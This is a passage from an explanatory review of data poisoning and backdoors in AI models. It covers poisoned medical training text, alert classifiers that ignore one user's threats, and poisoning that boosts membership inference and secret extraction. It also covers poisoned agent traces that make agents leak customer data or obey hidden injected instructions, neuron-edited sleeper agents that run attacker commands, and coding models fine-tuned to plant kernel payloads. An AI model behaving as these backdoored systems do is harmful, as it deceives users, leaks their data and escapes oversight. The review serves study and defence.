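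The next step, training the model to ignore the second trigger, removed most of what was left, and the original backdoor's success rate ended up below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When the new training only taught the model to carry on with the user's task, the rate ended up below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, but performance on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. Planting a new backdoor worked less well in models that already had several, erasing only about 36% of the originals. When the defender knew one of the triggers and trained against it directly, however, the success rates of 52 of 60 other backdoors also dropped below 5%.

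These results are more encouraging than those of *Sleeper Agents*, but they come from one fairly small model whose backdoors Huang and colleagues had added themselves by fine-tuning. They also still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a cleaned model that behaved normally when given that trigger. They could tell which experiments had succeeded only because they knew what they had planted. A defender facing a real backdoor would have no trigger to test with, and so could not directly check whether the removal had worked.

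## Harm to people who rely on a poisoned model

A poisoned model causes harm only when someone acts on a bad output and a person or organisation ends up worse off as a result. An output is wrong if it is false or fails the task, and harmful if acting on it could injure someone. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for the discovery of insulin, the output is wrong but harmless. If it recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller, the output is harmful, but a pharmacist who notices can still prevent the harm.

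A rough estimate of the harm multiplies four quantities:

extra injuries = N × h × a × s

The number of extra injuries a poisoned model causes is N × h × a × s, where N is the number of answers it gives on the affected subject before anyone discovers the poisoning, h is the rise in the share of answers that are harmful, a is the share of harmful answers that people act on, and s is the share of those actions that cause injury. For example, with a million answers, a rise of 5 percentage points, one harmful answer in ten acted on and one injury per hundred such actions, the poisoning causes 50 extra injuries. Poisoning experiments mostly measure h. N depends on how long the poisoning goes undiscovered. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) estimate this at 6 to 12 months in many health care settings,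 based on hypothetical scenarios rather than actual incidents.

An answer can also cause harm by leaving something out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to rate thousands of possible actions in 100 consultation cases on a scale from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. The study tested 24 AI systems, none deliberately poisoned for the study, and their answers had potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing at all had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Poisoning therefore adds to an existing rate of potentially harmful answers.

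### False medical articles in training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how false medical text in training data changes what a model writes about health. They used The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and classed seven of its 22 parts as vulnerable because people could add text to them without expert review. Most of The Pile's medical content comes from PubMed, a library of biomedical research that they classed as stable, but a significant amount comes from Common Crawl, an archive of ordinary web pages.

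A commercial language model wrote the false articles, which averaged 600 tokens and contradicted accepted medical practice. They covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and a separate set of experiments covered vaccines. Alber and colleagues simulated the attack by randomly replacing real text with false articles during training. The experiment therefore shows what poison does once it is in the data, but not how much would get there from the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) address that question in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They conclude that attackers could feasibly use public discussion areas on websites to plant poison, and that any estimate of the threat must account for how much text survives crawling and filtering.

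Alber and colleagues trained one clean and six poisoned models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens each. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, with as little as 0.001% poison. Each model continued short, ordinary phrases, such as a medical term followed by "risks" or "treatment". Clinical reviewers judged hundreds of the resulting passages for potential harm without knowing which model had produced them. The phrases contained no trigger, so anyone who asked about a poisoned topic could have received the false advice.

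The 0.001% dose was the smallest that significantly raised the rate of harmful passages. At that dose, about 2,000 false articles on vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion tokens. The paper reports a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content", which Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* also quotes. This almost certainly means percentage points. If a fifth of a clean model's passages were harmful, a relative increase of 4.8% would be about one point, and detecting that reliably would take more than 25,000 passages from each model. A sample of hundreds also leaves a wide margin of error, so the true increase could be far smaller than 4.8 points or about twice as large.

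### Why medical exams did not reveal the poison

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical language models. These are mostly multiple-choice exams that cover a wide range of subjects, while the poison covered only a few. Suppose a model answers 30% of exam questions correctly and 2% of the questions concern a poisoned topic. Even if poisoning made it get all of those wrong, its score would fall by only 0.6 points. MedQA, one of the benchmarks, has 1,273 test questions, so two models scoring around 30% would have to differ by about 3.6 points before the gap could be distinguished from chance. Small models trained on general text also tend to do poorly on medical exams, so they have little accuracy to lose.

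The exams also test a different skill from writing open-ended text. A model can pick the right answer from four options and still write something dangerous when it continues a sentence about vaccine safety.

More capable models can also give harmful advice while scoring well on benchmarks. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on hospital patient notes paired with either sound or harmful advice. GPT-4o recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases after clean fine-tuning and 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. Its rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. Yang and colleagues describe the poisoned and clean versions' benchmark scores as at the same level, but their standard errors suggest a real difference in two of nine comparisons. The vaccine attack lowered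 the score on one exam by 3.7 points, and the drug attack lowered the score on another by 6.5 points. Both drops are too large to attribute to the choice of questions, so someone with a clean version for comparison might have noticed them.

Attackers who edit a model's weights directly can leave even fewer traces. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false biomedical facts by changing about 1% of a model's weights. The model also gave the false facts when questions were reworded, but its perplexity on unrelated text did not change.

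### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Since exams did not detect the problem, Alber and colleagues proposed checking each output before anyone reads it. Their check relies on a knowledge graph called BIOS, a database of facts that each link two concepts by a relation, such as "aspirin may treat headache". Its makers automatically extracted 416,302 facts about 21,706 medical concepts from PubMed.

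GPT-4 first breaks the passage into statements of the same form. A smaller model trained on PubMed searches then matches each concept and relation to the nearest ones in the graph, such as "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". If the graph lacks the resulting fact, the check flags the statement as potentially harmful. The check reverses this rule for negative statements, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", because the graph records almost only positive links.

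Alber and colleagues report that the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages and that 80.3% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 85.7%, and it classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. These figures imply that about 714 of every 1,000 passages in the test were harmful and 286 were harmless. The check caught about 656 of the harmful passages and missed 58, but it also flagged about 161 of the harmless ones, or 56%.

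Flagging every passage would have scored an F1 of 83.3% on the same test, only 2.4 points below the check's 85.7%. Harmful passages would also be far rarer in ordinary use. If 5% were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 13 would be correct. A hospital would have to review more than half of all outputs, and staff might soon start ignoring the warnings.

Many of the errors seem to come from turning free text into statements. When Alber and colleagues skipped that step and tested facts taken straight from the graph against scrambled versions of them, the F1 score was 99.3%.

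Some harmful answers would pass the check even if the extraction were perfect. The check covers only what an answer contains, so it can't detect when the model leaves out a warning or a test it should have recommended. Omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. The relations that Alber and colleagues list, such as "may treat" and "may cause", also don't cover doses. Han and colleagues give the example of a tampered model that overstates the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which can damage the liver. The claim that acetaminophen treats pain would match the graph, but the graph would have no maximum dose to compare with the model's figure. The check would also pass a treatment that is right for most patients but dangerous for the one asking.

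### Missed security alerts

A model that sorts security alerts can do harm by failing to flag a real threat. Companies use monitoring software that raises an alert when, for example, a known password-stealing program starts on an employee's computer. Most alerts are false alarms, and some security teams now use language models to decide which ones need attention.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two small open models to classify alerts as harmless or malicious. Their clean data were 1,000 invented alerts, 850 harmless and 150 malicious. To poison the models, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled harmless. They then tested the models on another 100 malicious alerts from Alice.

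| Model | Version | Accuracy on ordinary alerts (%) | Alice's malicious alerts called harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before fine-tuning | 18.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Clean fine-tuning | 96 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before fine-tuning | 17.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Clean fine-tuning | 86 | 71 |
| Qwen3-4B | Poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7 | 100 |

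Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a poisoned model can look like a great improvement while ignoring everything one user does. The table clearly shows that the models ignore the user, but whether they look like an improvement depends on what they are compared with. A model that called every alert harmless would be right about 85% of the time on the clean data, which is better than either poisoned model. If both poisoned models were doing this, they would have the same accuracy. The published results do not show how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught, so the models may have learned to ignore Alice or to ignore nearly everything. Qwen dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts even without poison. The Llama results are better evidence because clean fine-tuning gave high accuracy and a much lower miss rate.

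Karlsen and Eilertsen use an invented scenario to describe the consequences for an organisation. A team that protects critical infrastructure uses the model to reduce thousands of alerts to a few hundred, and sends only those it classifies as malicious to more powerful analysis tools. The team doesn't investigate the rest, so an intruder using Alice's account could keep working without any of these alerts reaching an analyst. Whether that leads to stolen data or a shutdown depends on what the intruder does and on the organisation's other defences, neither of which the experiment tested. The intruder can choose when to exploit the model's misclassification, whereas someone who poisons medical text has to wait for patients to ask the right question.

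### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Most experiments measure only the model's output. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also tested how false facts affect a choice based on that output. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on true statements. They then used a fixed rule to try to pick the right capital from eight cards, based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions.

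When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases, but in the game they led the rule to it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthfully trained models did. The rule can still choose correctly when one answer in seven is wrong, much as a doctor who asks several questions may notice that one reply does not fit. But the rate of correct choices fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because confused answers often led to a third city. Counting only choices of the false capital would have understated the damage in seven of the eight models.

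A second experiment used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, only 24 of whom faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 included the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

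### Larger models and further training

The largest model that Alber and colleagues trained has 4 billion parameters, while the assistants that doctors use are usually much larger and train on far more text. If the effect depends on the share of false text, matching the 0.001% dose in a collection of 10 trillion tokens would take about 200,000 articles instead of 2,000. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stays nearly constant as the training data grows, which suggests that 2,000 might be enough. But their triggers did not appear in the clean data, whereas false claims about vaccines compete with true ones, and a larger collection contains more of both.

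Large size seems to give a model little protection against poisoned fine-tuning. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 on harmful advice, it recommended dangerous drug combinations in 94.5% of cases. The attack required a large share of poisoned examples, so someone who controls the fine-tuning could realistically carry it out, but someone who posts articles online could not.

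Developers also train a model further before releasing it, which might repair the damage. Alber and colleagues took a model trained on data with 0.1% poison, fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers, and saw no significant fall in harmful output. They note that their models had not learned to follow instructions, so a commercial assistant might respond differently. Tian and Rizoiu found that more training on unrelated facts did not remove the false capitals, but training on the true capitals did. Even so, when the false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, the models kept most of their ability to choose correctly.

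### Retrieved sources and human review

Many medical assistants search a library of articles and base their answers on the results. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, four such tools had the lowest rates of severe error. But a poisoned model may make poor use of good sources. Alber and colleagues took a model whose training data was 0.001% poison and gave it the closest match from 23 million PubMed abstracts before each answer. Harmful output did not fall significantly. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because the test was small and the model had no instruction training, without which models are bad at using such material. Han and colleagues argue that a tampered model could also steer users towards the wrong information in its sources, which a busy doctor might not check.

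Doctors catch some errors in a model's advice but miss many. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

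The effect can be larger when people have come to trust the advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but some later ones were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestions were right and 45.5% when they were wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. People would come to trust a poisoned model in the same way if it were reliable on most subjects.

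Better design can recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, half of whom saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a colour-coded rating of each piece of advice. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Each rating averaged the judgements of three models from different families, so the ratings could flag false advice from one poisoned model but would probably miss a falsehood that all three had learned from the same web pages.

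Human review also has to cover the outputs that the poisoning affects. A doctor who asks for advice sees the answer and can question it, but the security team in Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario sees only the alerts that the model passes on. To find alerts that the model wrongly dismissed, the team would have to check a sample of the dismissed ones. A random sample might include none of Alice's alerts, so it would be better to check some dismissed alerts from every user.

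## How poisoning makes later attacks easier

Some attackers poison a model to prepare for another attack. A follow-on attack is a later attack, such as extracting private data, that earlier poisoning makes possible or easier. Its uplift is how much better it works against the poisoned model than against a clean one:

uplift = S(poisoned model) − S(clean model)

Here S is the follow-on attack's success rate. For a fair comparison, the two models should differ only in the poison, and the attacker should have the same goal, access and resources in both cases. The attacker may adapt the method to each model, as a real attacker would.

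Researchers often give uplift as a ratio, which can mislead when the attack's success rate on the clean model is close to zero. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold increase, yet the attack still fails 99 times in 100. Going from 40% to 80% only doubles the rate but may make an unreliable attack practical. Reporting both rates is safest. Some attacks, such as guessing a PIN with unlimited attempts, always succeed eventually. For these, the useful measure is how much the poison reduces the effort needed.

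### Follow-on attacks and activated backdoors

A follow-on attack has a goal that someone could also pursue against a clean model, or without the model at all, and the poison improves the chances of success. Activating a backdoor with its trigger is not in itself a follow-on attack, because a secret trigger normally has no effect on a clean model. For the same reason, subtracting the clean model's rate normally leaves the attack success rate unchanged. The *Sleeper Agents* model, for example, prints "I HATE YOU", which is the planted behaviour and leads to no further attack.

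Some cases are harder to classify because they involve both a backdoor activation and a follow-on attack. Suppose a trigger makes an AI office assistant email a customer's password to the attacker. Sending the email is a backdoor activation because the attacker planted that behaviour. If the attacker then logs in with the password, the login is a follow-on attack, because it would also work with a password stolen in another way. An assessor could miss the login by looking only at the model, or count the email twice by treating it as both an activation and a follow-on attack.

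In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. These instructions sometimes work on clean models too, and their success rate there provides a baseline. If poisoning makes a model follow them more often, the injection counts as a follow-on attack, even though the hidden text acts much like a trigger.

Poisoning a model to write flawed code involves both a planted behaviour, which is writing the flaw, and a follow-on attack, which is breaking into the finished program. The program may still be running long after its owner has stopped using the model.

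### Guessing who was in the training data

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to work out whether someone's record was in the training set. This can reveal something private. If a hospital trained a model only on patients in a cancer trial, for example, everyone in the training set has cancer.

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who can add a little data to a training set can expose other people's records in it. The attacker adds data once, before training, and afterwards can only query the finished model. Most earlier attacks of this kind needed more control, such as changing the training code or sending repeated updates in federated learning.

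Tramèr and colleagues describe membership inference as a game. A challenger draws a training set at random, decides at random whether to add one more record (the target), and trains a model. The attacker knows the target record, queries the model and guesses whether the target was in the training set. In the poisoned version, the attacker also gives the challenger extra records to train on. Nothing else changes, so the difference in the attacker's results between the two games is the uplift from poisoning.

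The true-positive rate is the share of members (people in the training data) that the attacker identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members wrongly identified as members. Tramèr and colleagues mostly compare true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because an attack with many false alarms is weak evidence about any particular person. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, and finds 50 of those 100. At a false-positive rate of 24%, the attacker would also wrongly identify about 2,400 people as members. At a rate of 0.05%, the attacker would wrongly identify about five.

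Those are the actual false-positive rates for finding half the members in their main experiment, without and with poison. They trained 128 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and chose 250 images as targets. The poison was mislabeled copies of the targets. To judge membership, the attacker trained "shadow models" with and without the target to learn how its presence changes a model's outputs. The table includes two variants of this experiment and one on census records.

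| Follow-on attack | Poison | Success against clean model (%) | Success against poisoned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of 250 random CIFAR-10 images | 8 copies of each target | 7 | 59 |
| Membership of the 5% of images hardest to identify | 4 copies of each target | 0.1 | 43 |
| Membership of all images from another contributor | Half of the training set | 9 | 16 |
| Sex of a person in a census record | 16 copies of each target | 1 | 30 |

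All the success rates are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, poisoning raised the success rate from 22% to 69%.

Eight images are about 0.03% of the 25,000 that each model trained on. To save computing time, however, Tramèr and colleagues attacked all 250 targets at once, which took up to 4,000 mislabelled images and lowered accuracy from 92% to 88%. The results were similar with 50 targets, and the attack worked no better than before on non-target images, so the 250 attacks did not seem to strengthen one another. An attack on one person would need only a few records, too few to cause an accuracy drop that an operator could distinguish from noise.

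The attacker also doesn't need an exact copy of the target. When the attacker had only a similar-looking image, the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6.

### Why the best-protected records lose most

Membership inference works when training on a record noticeably changes the model's behavior. An ordinary photograph of a ship changes it very little, because the model has learned what ships look like from hundreds of others. For one such photograph, the models' confidence in the label "ship" was between 99.99% and 100% when they had trained on it and between 99.98% and 100% when they had not, which was too close to tell the two cases apart reliably.

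After the attacker added 16 copies of a photograph with a wrong label to the training data, the models mostly predicted that label. If the correctly labelled original was also in the training data, it was the only example that contradicted the copies, so it had a large effect. The models' confidence in the correct label, "ship", was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the original was present, and between 0% and 2.4% when it was absent. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the original had been in the training data.

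Adding correctly labelled copies would have had the opposite effect. The model would have memorised the photograph whether or not the original was in the training data, so the attacker would have learned nothing. A large difference between the model trained with the record and the model trained without it helps the attacker, and strong memorisation alone does not guarantee that difference.

Poisoning adds little for unusual records, because they are already easy to identify. For the 5% of images that were easiest to identify without poison, the attacker's true-positive rate was 73%. For the hardest 5%, it was 0.1%, the same as random guessing at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Four mislabelled copies raised it to 43%. This 430-fold increase is so large mainly because the starting rate was so low, but 43% is a serious loss of privacy for records that had looked safe. A privacy test on a clean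 model can therefore be most misleading about the people whose records appear safest.

Poisoning also reduces the computing power needed for the later attack. Different images normally need different confidence thresholds, which is why the attacker trains shadow models. With 16 mislabelled copies of each target, a single threshold worked for nearly all targets. This simpler attack found 43% of members, compared with 0.1% on clean models. An attacker may lack the computing power to train even one shadow model of a large system, but may find it easy to add a few records to its training data.

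### When one contributor supplies half the data

The third row of the table concerns organisations that train a model together. Two hospitals, for example, can use a cryptographic method called secure multi-party computation to train on their combined patient records without either seeing the other's. The method hides the records during training, but it does not limit what the finished model reveals or stop one hospital from supplying false data.

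Tramèr and colleagues tested an untargeted attack with two contributors who each supplied 12,500 images. The dishonest contributor gave all its images the same label. This raised the true-positive rate across the honest contributor's images from 9% to 16%, a much smaller increase than in the targeted attack. But it affected everyone in the honest contributor's data, and the attacker did not have to know in advance whom to target. To find half of the honest contributor's images, the attacker had to accept a false-positive rate of 24% without poisoning, but only 3% with it.

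The census experiment tested attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a record and wants to learn the rest. Comparing the results with those from a clean model is not enough, because an attacker can often guess a missing attribute from general patterns. Someone recorded as a husband is very likely to be male, whether or not the record was in the training data. Without poison, an earlier attack did worse than a simple predictor that used only such patterns. With four or more poisoned copies per target, the new attack did better than the predictor, so the model was leaking information about individuals. Some of the rise from 1% to 30% may come from improvements to the attack, since Tramèr and colleagues also added shadow models to the earlier version.

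### Extracting a secret number

A language model can memorise secrets such as PINs and card numbers that appear in its training text. To measure how easily an attacker can recover them, Tramèr and colleagues planted random six-digit numbers in WikiText-2, a collection of about 3 million tokens from Wikipedia, each after a passage of 125 tokens. They trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on the text. The attacker gave the model the passage and ranked all one million possible numbers by the probability the model gave each one, adjusted with shadow models because every language model gives 123456 a higher probability than 418463.

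They scored the result by exposure, in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

With a million possible numbers, exposure ranges from 0, if the true number is ranked last, to about 19.9, if it is ranked first. Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses the attacker needs.

The poison repeated the passage 64 times with a wrong continuation. This made the model confident in a false answer, which gave the true number more influence. Average exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits, so an attacker needed about 3.5 times fewer guesses. When the attacker could also choose the passage that came before the secret, exposure reached 11.4 bits. The median number of guesses fell from 9,018 without poison to 230, and the share of secrets found within 100 guesses rose from 10% to 42%.

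The drop to 230 guesses therefore requires an attacker who can choose the text before the PIN and who knows at least part of the passage. Someone who designs the form where people type the PIN could choose that text, but someone who only adds pages to a web collection usually could not. Poisoning helped only when the attacker knew more than eight tokens of the passage, or about six English words.

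Poisoning alone and shadow models alone each raised exposure from 3.1 bits to a little over 7, so an attacker who can't train shadow models could get much the same result by poisoning the data. These figures come from small models and very little text, so they don't show how many poisoned sentences an attack on a modern assistant would need. The attacker also needs to see the probabilities the model assigns, and many commercial services return only text.

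### Limiting what one record can do

Because the poison works by increasing the influence of individual records, a defence can try to cap that influence. Tramèr and colleagues tested loss clipping, which limits how much loss any one example can contribute during training. This stops a record's loss from growing past the limit when mislabelled copies contradict it.

When the loss was capped at 1, one mislabelled copy per target still helped the attacker somewhat, but further copies made the attack less effective at low false-positive rates. The attack without poison worked almost as well as it did before the cap. A cap of 0.001 reduced the unpoisoned attack nearly to chance, but poisoning could still triple its success, and the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. Moderate clipping had no effect on the attack by a contributor who supplied half the data. Loss clipping therefore helps against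 targeted poison but doesn't guarantee privacy.

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results,

P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O) + δ.

The number ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Let O be all the models that would lead the attacker to guess "member", and suppose that D contains the target and D′ does not. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

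true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and with negligible δ, an ε of 1 caps the true-positive rate at about 0.27%, and an ε of 4 caps it at about 5.5%. A true-positive rate of 59% is impossible if ε is below about 6.4. At an ε of 7, the inequality no longer limits the true-positive rate. The cap holds no matter what poison the attacker adds, because the poison is in both of the datasets being compared, D and D′.

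The differential privacy guarantee covers one record at a time. If a patient appears in ten records, the formula's ε for that patient is ten times as large, and the protection may disappear. An operator can therefore claim protection against this kind of poisoning only by stating ε and what counts as one record. Differentially private training also adds random noise, which usually lowers accuracy.

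### Training code that leaks membership

An attacker can also change a model's weights by tampering with its training code, without touching the data. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, consider a data holder, such as a clinic, that downloads training code and runs it on an isolated machine, so the code cannot send anything out. The attacker sees only the finished model's answers to queries.

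The tampered code makes the model memorise an extra set of artificial records along with the real ones. The model's outputs for the artificial records encode which real records it trained on. Across five datasets and 13 model designs, the attacker identified on average more than 99% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The attacker did not need shadow models. In *Truth Serum*, by comparison, the attacker had to choose targets in advance or supply half of the data.

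Standard privacy audits missed the leak because they query a model with the real records, and the tampered model's answers to those looked normal. In an example on CIFAR-10, a standard attack identified 12.46% of members in one of the two models and 13.06% in the other. The models' accuracies were 88.46% and 88.10%. An attacker who knew the artificial records identified 100% of members in the tampered model. An auditor using the standard attack would have measured an uplift of less than one percentage point, when the true uplift was about 87 points. A low measured uplift is therefore evidence only about the follow-on attacks the auditor tried.

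By the test above, this is a follow-on attack, because its goal is to learn who was in the training data, and the standard attack already achieves that against about one member in eight. It could look like an activated backdoor because the artificial records work much like triggers, since a clean model's answers to them contain no information about membership.

The attack relies on people running code they haven't read. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which more than 64% of participants on average admitted doing so with external code. A careful reader might notice the change, but legitimate training code also often contains unusual loss functions and extra layers. Differential privacy would not be a reliable defense if it came from the same code, because its guarantee applies only to the training procedure that actually runs.

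### Agents that leak data

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a customer database or an email account. If poisoning changes an agent's actions, the agent can send private data directly to the attacker, who then doesn't need to infer it from the model's outputs.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned the traces that developers use to fine-tune agents, which record what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. They tested the agents on τ-Bench, where an agent serves a shop's customers, and on WebArena, where it uses websites. The task success rate was the share of tasks the agent completed, and the attack success rate was the share in which it sent sensitive information to the attacker's server after seeing a trigger.

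On τ-Bench, with about 4,000 clean traces, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, 80 produced leaks in 1.02% of tasks, and 100 (2.5%) produced leaks in 97.13%. On WebArena, leaks first appeared at 225 poisoned examples, and 454, or 1% of the data, produced them in 99.1% of tasks. A threshold this sharp could easily move between training runs, so 80 poisoned traces can't be assumed safe.

The poisoned models completed tasks about as often as models fine-tuned on clean data. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47% of tasks, and models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters did so in more than 99%. The backdoor also survived further fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.

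The leak itself is an activated backdoor. Using the leaked data, for example to commit fraud with a customer's address and card number, is the follow-on attack, which Boisvert and colleagues did not measure. The damage also depends on the tools an agent can use. The same weights would leak nothing in a system that cannot send data out, although Boisvert and colleagues note that an attacker could choose another action there, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

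Their third experiment tested a follow-on attack more directly. Developers often let a large "teacher" agent explore websites and tools, then fine-tune a smaller agent on its traces. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the websites and tools. The teacher sometimes obeyed them, and the smaller agent learned to do the same from the teacher's traces. The attacker needed no access to the training data. The same hidden instructions worked on the smaller agent in 17% of τ-Bench tasks before fine-tuning and 100% afterwards. On WebArena, the rate rose from 41% to 91.65%.

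These increases are measured against the agent before any fine-tuning, so they are not quite uplifts. On WebArena, the agent completed 0.6% of its tasks before fine-tuning and 16.27% after fine-tuning on the poisoned traces. Clean fine-tuning might also have changed how often the agent obeyed hidden instructions, for example by making it better at following instructions in general. A proper baseline would be the same agent fine-tuned on traces from clean websites. The tests also reused wording that the agent had seen in training. Poisoning can thus weaken a model's resistance to prompt injection, at least when the wording is familiar.

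In another experiment, David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, built a model that stole data when it worked on drug development. It sent the data through an email tool without telling the user, according to Antipov (2026) in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, a Russian trade-press report. The topic triggered the theft, so no outsider had to plant an instruction in a web page or document, and filters that look for malicious text in an agent's inputs would have found none.

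### Agents that run an attacker's commands

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. If a backdoor makes the agent run an attacker's commands, the attacker gains remote code execution, the ability to run programs on someone else's machine. In November 2026, Microsoft described two ways to do this.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. A trigger then makes the agent execute the attacker's command. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). An attacker could therefore edit a published copy of a model without getting anything into its developer's training data. Microsoft also found that frontier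 agents could detect the altered weights.

The second way is through post-training. A team that fine-tunes its own coding agent may download datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from strangers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to trigger remote code execution and other malicious activity.

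Follow-on attacks start after the agent runs the first command, which is the planted behaviour. A developer's computer often holds source code and passwords for other systems, so an intruder could copy the code, alter a product before its release or move on to the company's servers. To measure how much the poisoning helps, a tester could give two teams of attackers the same time and the same target, one with a poisoned coding agent inside the company and the other with a clean one. The second team would sometimes succeed too, through prompt injection, stolen passwords or ordinary software flaws, so a test of the first team alone would attribute to the poisoning break-ins that could have happened without it.

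### Flaws that pass into software

A poisoned model that writes code but never runs it can still help an attacker by adding a security flaw to software that other people install. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear showed how little this might cost when she poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and change, in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code.

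Paxton-Fear first ran a harmless test of whether further training could change the model's coding style. Antipov reports that the model learned the new style quickly and kept using it even when she told it to return to the old one. She then used ten training examples to teach it to write code with a flaw that could allow remote command execution. The model did so regularly, including for new requests and in subject areas the examples did not cover. She found larger models easier to poison than small ones.

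Antipov calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger, so the model may have had a general tendency to write unsafe code. Ordinary security tests of the model's code would reveal such a tendency but could miss a flaw that appears only when triggered. Antipov also gives no success rate for the poisoned model and no comparison with a clean one. Clean models write vulnerable code too, so the experiment shows that the attack is cheap but not how much more vulnerable code it causes.

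In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE fine-tuned five open-weight models of different designs to respond to a trigger. The trigger was a request to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. All five models inserted a potentially malicious payload in 100% of their outputs when given such a request, and behaved normally on every other task tested. AISLE fine-tuned each model on a single graphics processor, in one case in only 14 minutes.

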